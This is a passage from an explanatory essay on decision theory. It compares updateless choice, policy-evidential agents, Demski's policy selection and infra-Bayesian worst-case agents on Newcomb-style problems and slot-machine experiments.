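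Even a tiny prior probability of the contrarian would prevent this. The agent could plan to one-box until it found the box empty and then switch to two-boxing. This plan earns as much as constant one-boxing against the usual predictor and about \$999 million against the contrarian, so the updateless agent would prefer it. A prior that gets the odds badly wrong does little harm as long as it does not rule out the truth.

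An agent cannot follow such a plan in a single round. If the usual predictor has probability $q$ and the contrarian $1-q$, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$ dollars and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)$, so one-boxing is better if $q$ is above 0.5005. An agent that misjudges $q$ can choose wrongly, and it has no later round in which to correct the mistake.

A commenter on Nesov's post made a similar point with "No-mega", who gives \$10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's amounts, an agent that may meet either of them should plan to pay Omega only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 per cent. Others replied that No-mega becomes irrelevant once Omega has appeared. An updateless agent cannot use that reply, because it has to judge its policy by the probabilities it started with. A better reply is that these probabilities should favour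 Omega, but that claim needs to be justified. Regret guarantees do not depend on it, though they require repeated play and mistakes that the learner can recover from.

### Choosing a policy after updating

An agent can choose whole policies and still not be updateless. Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to agents that act many times, and find two versions of EDT. An action-evidential agent predicts the next outcome from its history and its next action, while a policy-evidential agent predicts it from its history and everything it plans to do from now on.

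The distinction makes no difference for CDT. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on later actions gives no extra evidence about the next outcome, so the causal agent makes the same predictions either way. A causal agent that chooses a whole policy still two-boxes if the predictor has already filled the boxes.

Planning further ahead doesn't always help an evidential agent either. In one example, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for and remove it. The agent may later meet a kitten. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, treats this plan as evidence that it is free of the parasite, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent has not yet had to decide about a kitten, so it lacks this evidence and goes to the doctor.

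Another example lets the agent look inside the second box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look because they know they would take both boxes after seeing its contents. Everitt and colleagues think the best agent would not care whether it looked and would one-box either way. An updateless agent can do this by planning to one-box whatever it sees. The policy-evidential agent can't, because it takes its past observations as given and chooses a policy only for the future.

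Everitt and colleagues also let the agent pay \$300,000 to sign a contract that fines it \$2,000 for two-boxing. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. It then one-boxes and keeps \$700,000, instead of the \$1,000 it would have received without the contract. The evidential agents one-box without paying for a contract.

Mini-batching is more like this contract than like updateless choice, because committing to an action for a block influences later predictions in the ordinary causal way. Dai's theory also covers predictions that the agent's choice cannot cause. If a predictor runs a program that always gives the same output as $S$, choosing the output of $S$ also settles the output of that program, even if the predictor ran it years ago. Policy regret can capture this dependence only if whoever writes the loss functions builds it in.

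### Deciding how much to know

An agent can also make a worse choice by thinking for too long. In a variant of counterfactual mugging described on LessWrong, Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd digits as heads and even digits as tails. An agent that does not know the digit may want to commit to paying, but once it calculates that the digit is even, it has the same reason to refuse as if it had seen a coin land tails.

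Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposes an agent that chooses a policy early and acts on it later. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent first runs the inductor for a small number of steps $f(n)$, such as $\log n$, and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. The policy determines how the agent acts on the better beliefs it has after $n$ steps. If $f(n)$ steps are too few to work out the digit of pi, the agent chooses to pay.

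An agent using the method also one-boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing time than the predictor and can work out the prediction. As long as the predictor has enough time to predict which policy the agent will select, the agent does best by selecting one that one-boxes.

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick", because nothing in it determines $f$. The agent's beliefs make little sense if it chooses its policy too early, but if it waits too long, it already knows the fact it was supposed to ignore. Demski also sketches a proof that the method fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, however slowly $f$ grows. In this problem, a troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses as an experiment. Crossing deliberately would be safe, but the agent eventually finds an argument that crossing is bad and stops crossing.

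The choice of $f$ was still in dispute years later. In comments under the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding an earlier stage, in which the inductor's beliefs after $f(f(n))$ steps determine how the agent uses its beliefs after $f(n)$ steps to choose a policy. Demski preferred to follow human intuitions about which facts to ignore. He warned that an AI that ignored too much could hand control to "entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that ignored too little could miss chances to cooperate. Martín Soto argued that no general solution exists, because to know which information to ignore, an agent must either have thought about it already or have been lucky with its prior.

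The block length in mini-batching is a similar setting, and it can also be too short or too long. The regret bound gives a reasonable block length because the learner's losses over many rounds provide a standard for judging it, whereas a single decision about a digit of pi provides no such standard.

### Worst-case choice between policies

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel helped develop, applies a worst-case standard to whole policies. It separates risks to which the agent can assign probabilities from Knightian uncertainty, where it has no good basis for doing so. As Aryal and colleagues set it out, the agent has a set of possible ways to value the reward $r$, each of the form

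$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[r]+b,$$

where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over what might happen, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a constant. It judges a policy by the lowest value in the set and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. The set may depend on the policy, which allows for predictors that read it.

The constant $b$ gives the theory an updateless character. After seeing tails, an ordinary Bayesian leaves heads out of the calculation, while an infra-Bayesian agent adds the reward it expected from heads to $b$. In counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying would then total \$4,950 (\$5,000 in $b$ and −\$50 from tails), and refusing would total 0. An agent that calculates $b$ separately for each policy would therefore still pay after seeing tails, provided any later rescaling is the same for all policies. This is an illustration, and Aryal and colleagues did not test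 counterfactual mugging.

The worst-case standard can still lead the agent to refuse to pay. If it knows only that the chance of heads lies within some range, it judges paying by the lowest chance in that range. With Nesov's amounts, it pays if that lowest chance is above about 1 per cent. If it can't rule out a coin that always lands tails, it refuses.

Aryal and colleagues' Newcomb experiment gave the agent all the relevant facts, but their other experiments had more uncertainty. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines whose probabilities of paying 1 may change every round. The probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 for machine 1, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for machine 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays machine 2 because its lowest probability is higher. The agent's regret can be at most 0.3 a round, compared with 0.5 for a Bayesian that is certain machine 1 is better. Such a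 Bayesian is easy to outperform, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose machine 2.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps playing machine 2 even if machine 1 always has the better odds. If the chances stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 for 10,000 rounds, its regret would be 3,000, while EXP3's would be at most about 167 on average. An agent that secures the highest guaranteed reward can therefore have linear regret, even when the environment does not react to it.

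Another experiment tests what happens when a Bayesian prior is badly wrong. Two machines pay 1 with chances of 0.3 and 0.7, but in risky worlds the better machine sometimes costs the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents expect either 99 per cent or 1 per cent of worlds to be risky, and choose the machine with the higher expected reward. The results were:

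| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian. Each play of the worse machine in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so this median is equivalent to 99 such plays. Because the agent avoids the better machine, it misses the evidence that could show that machine is safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear.
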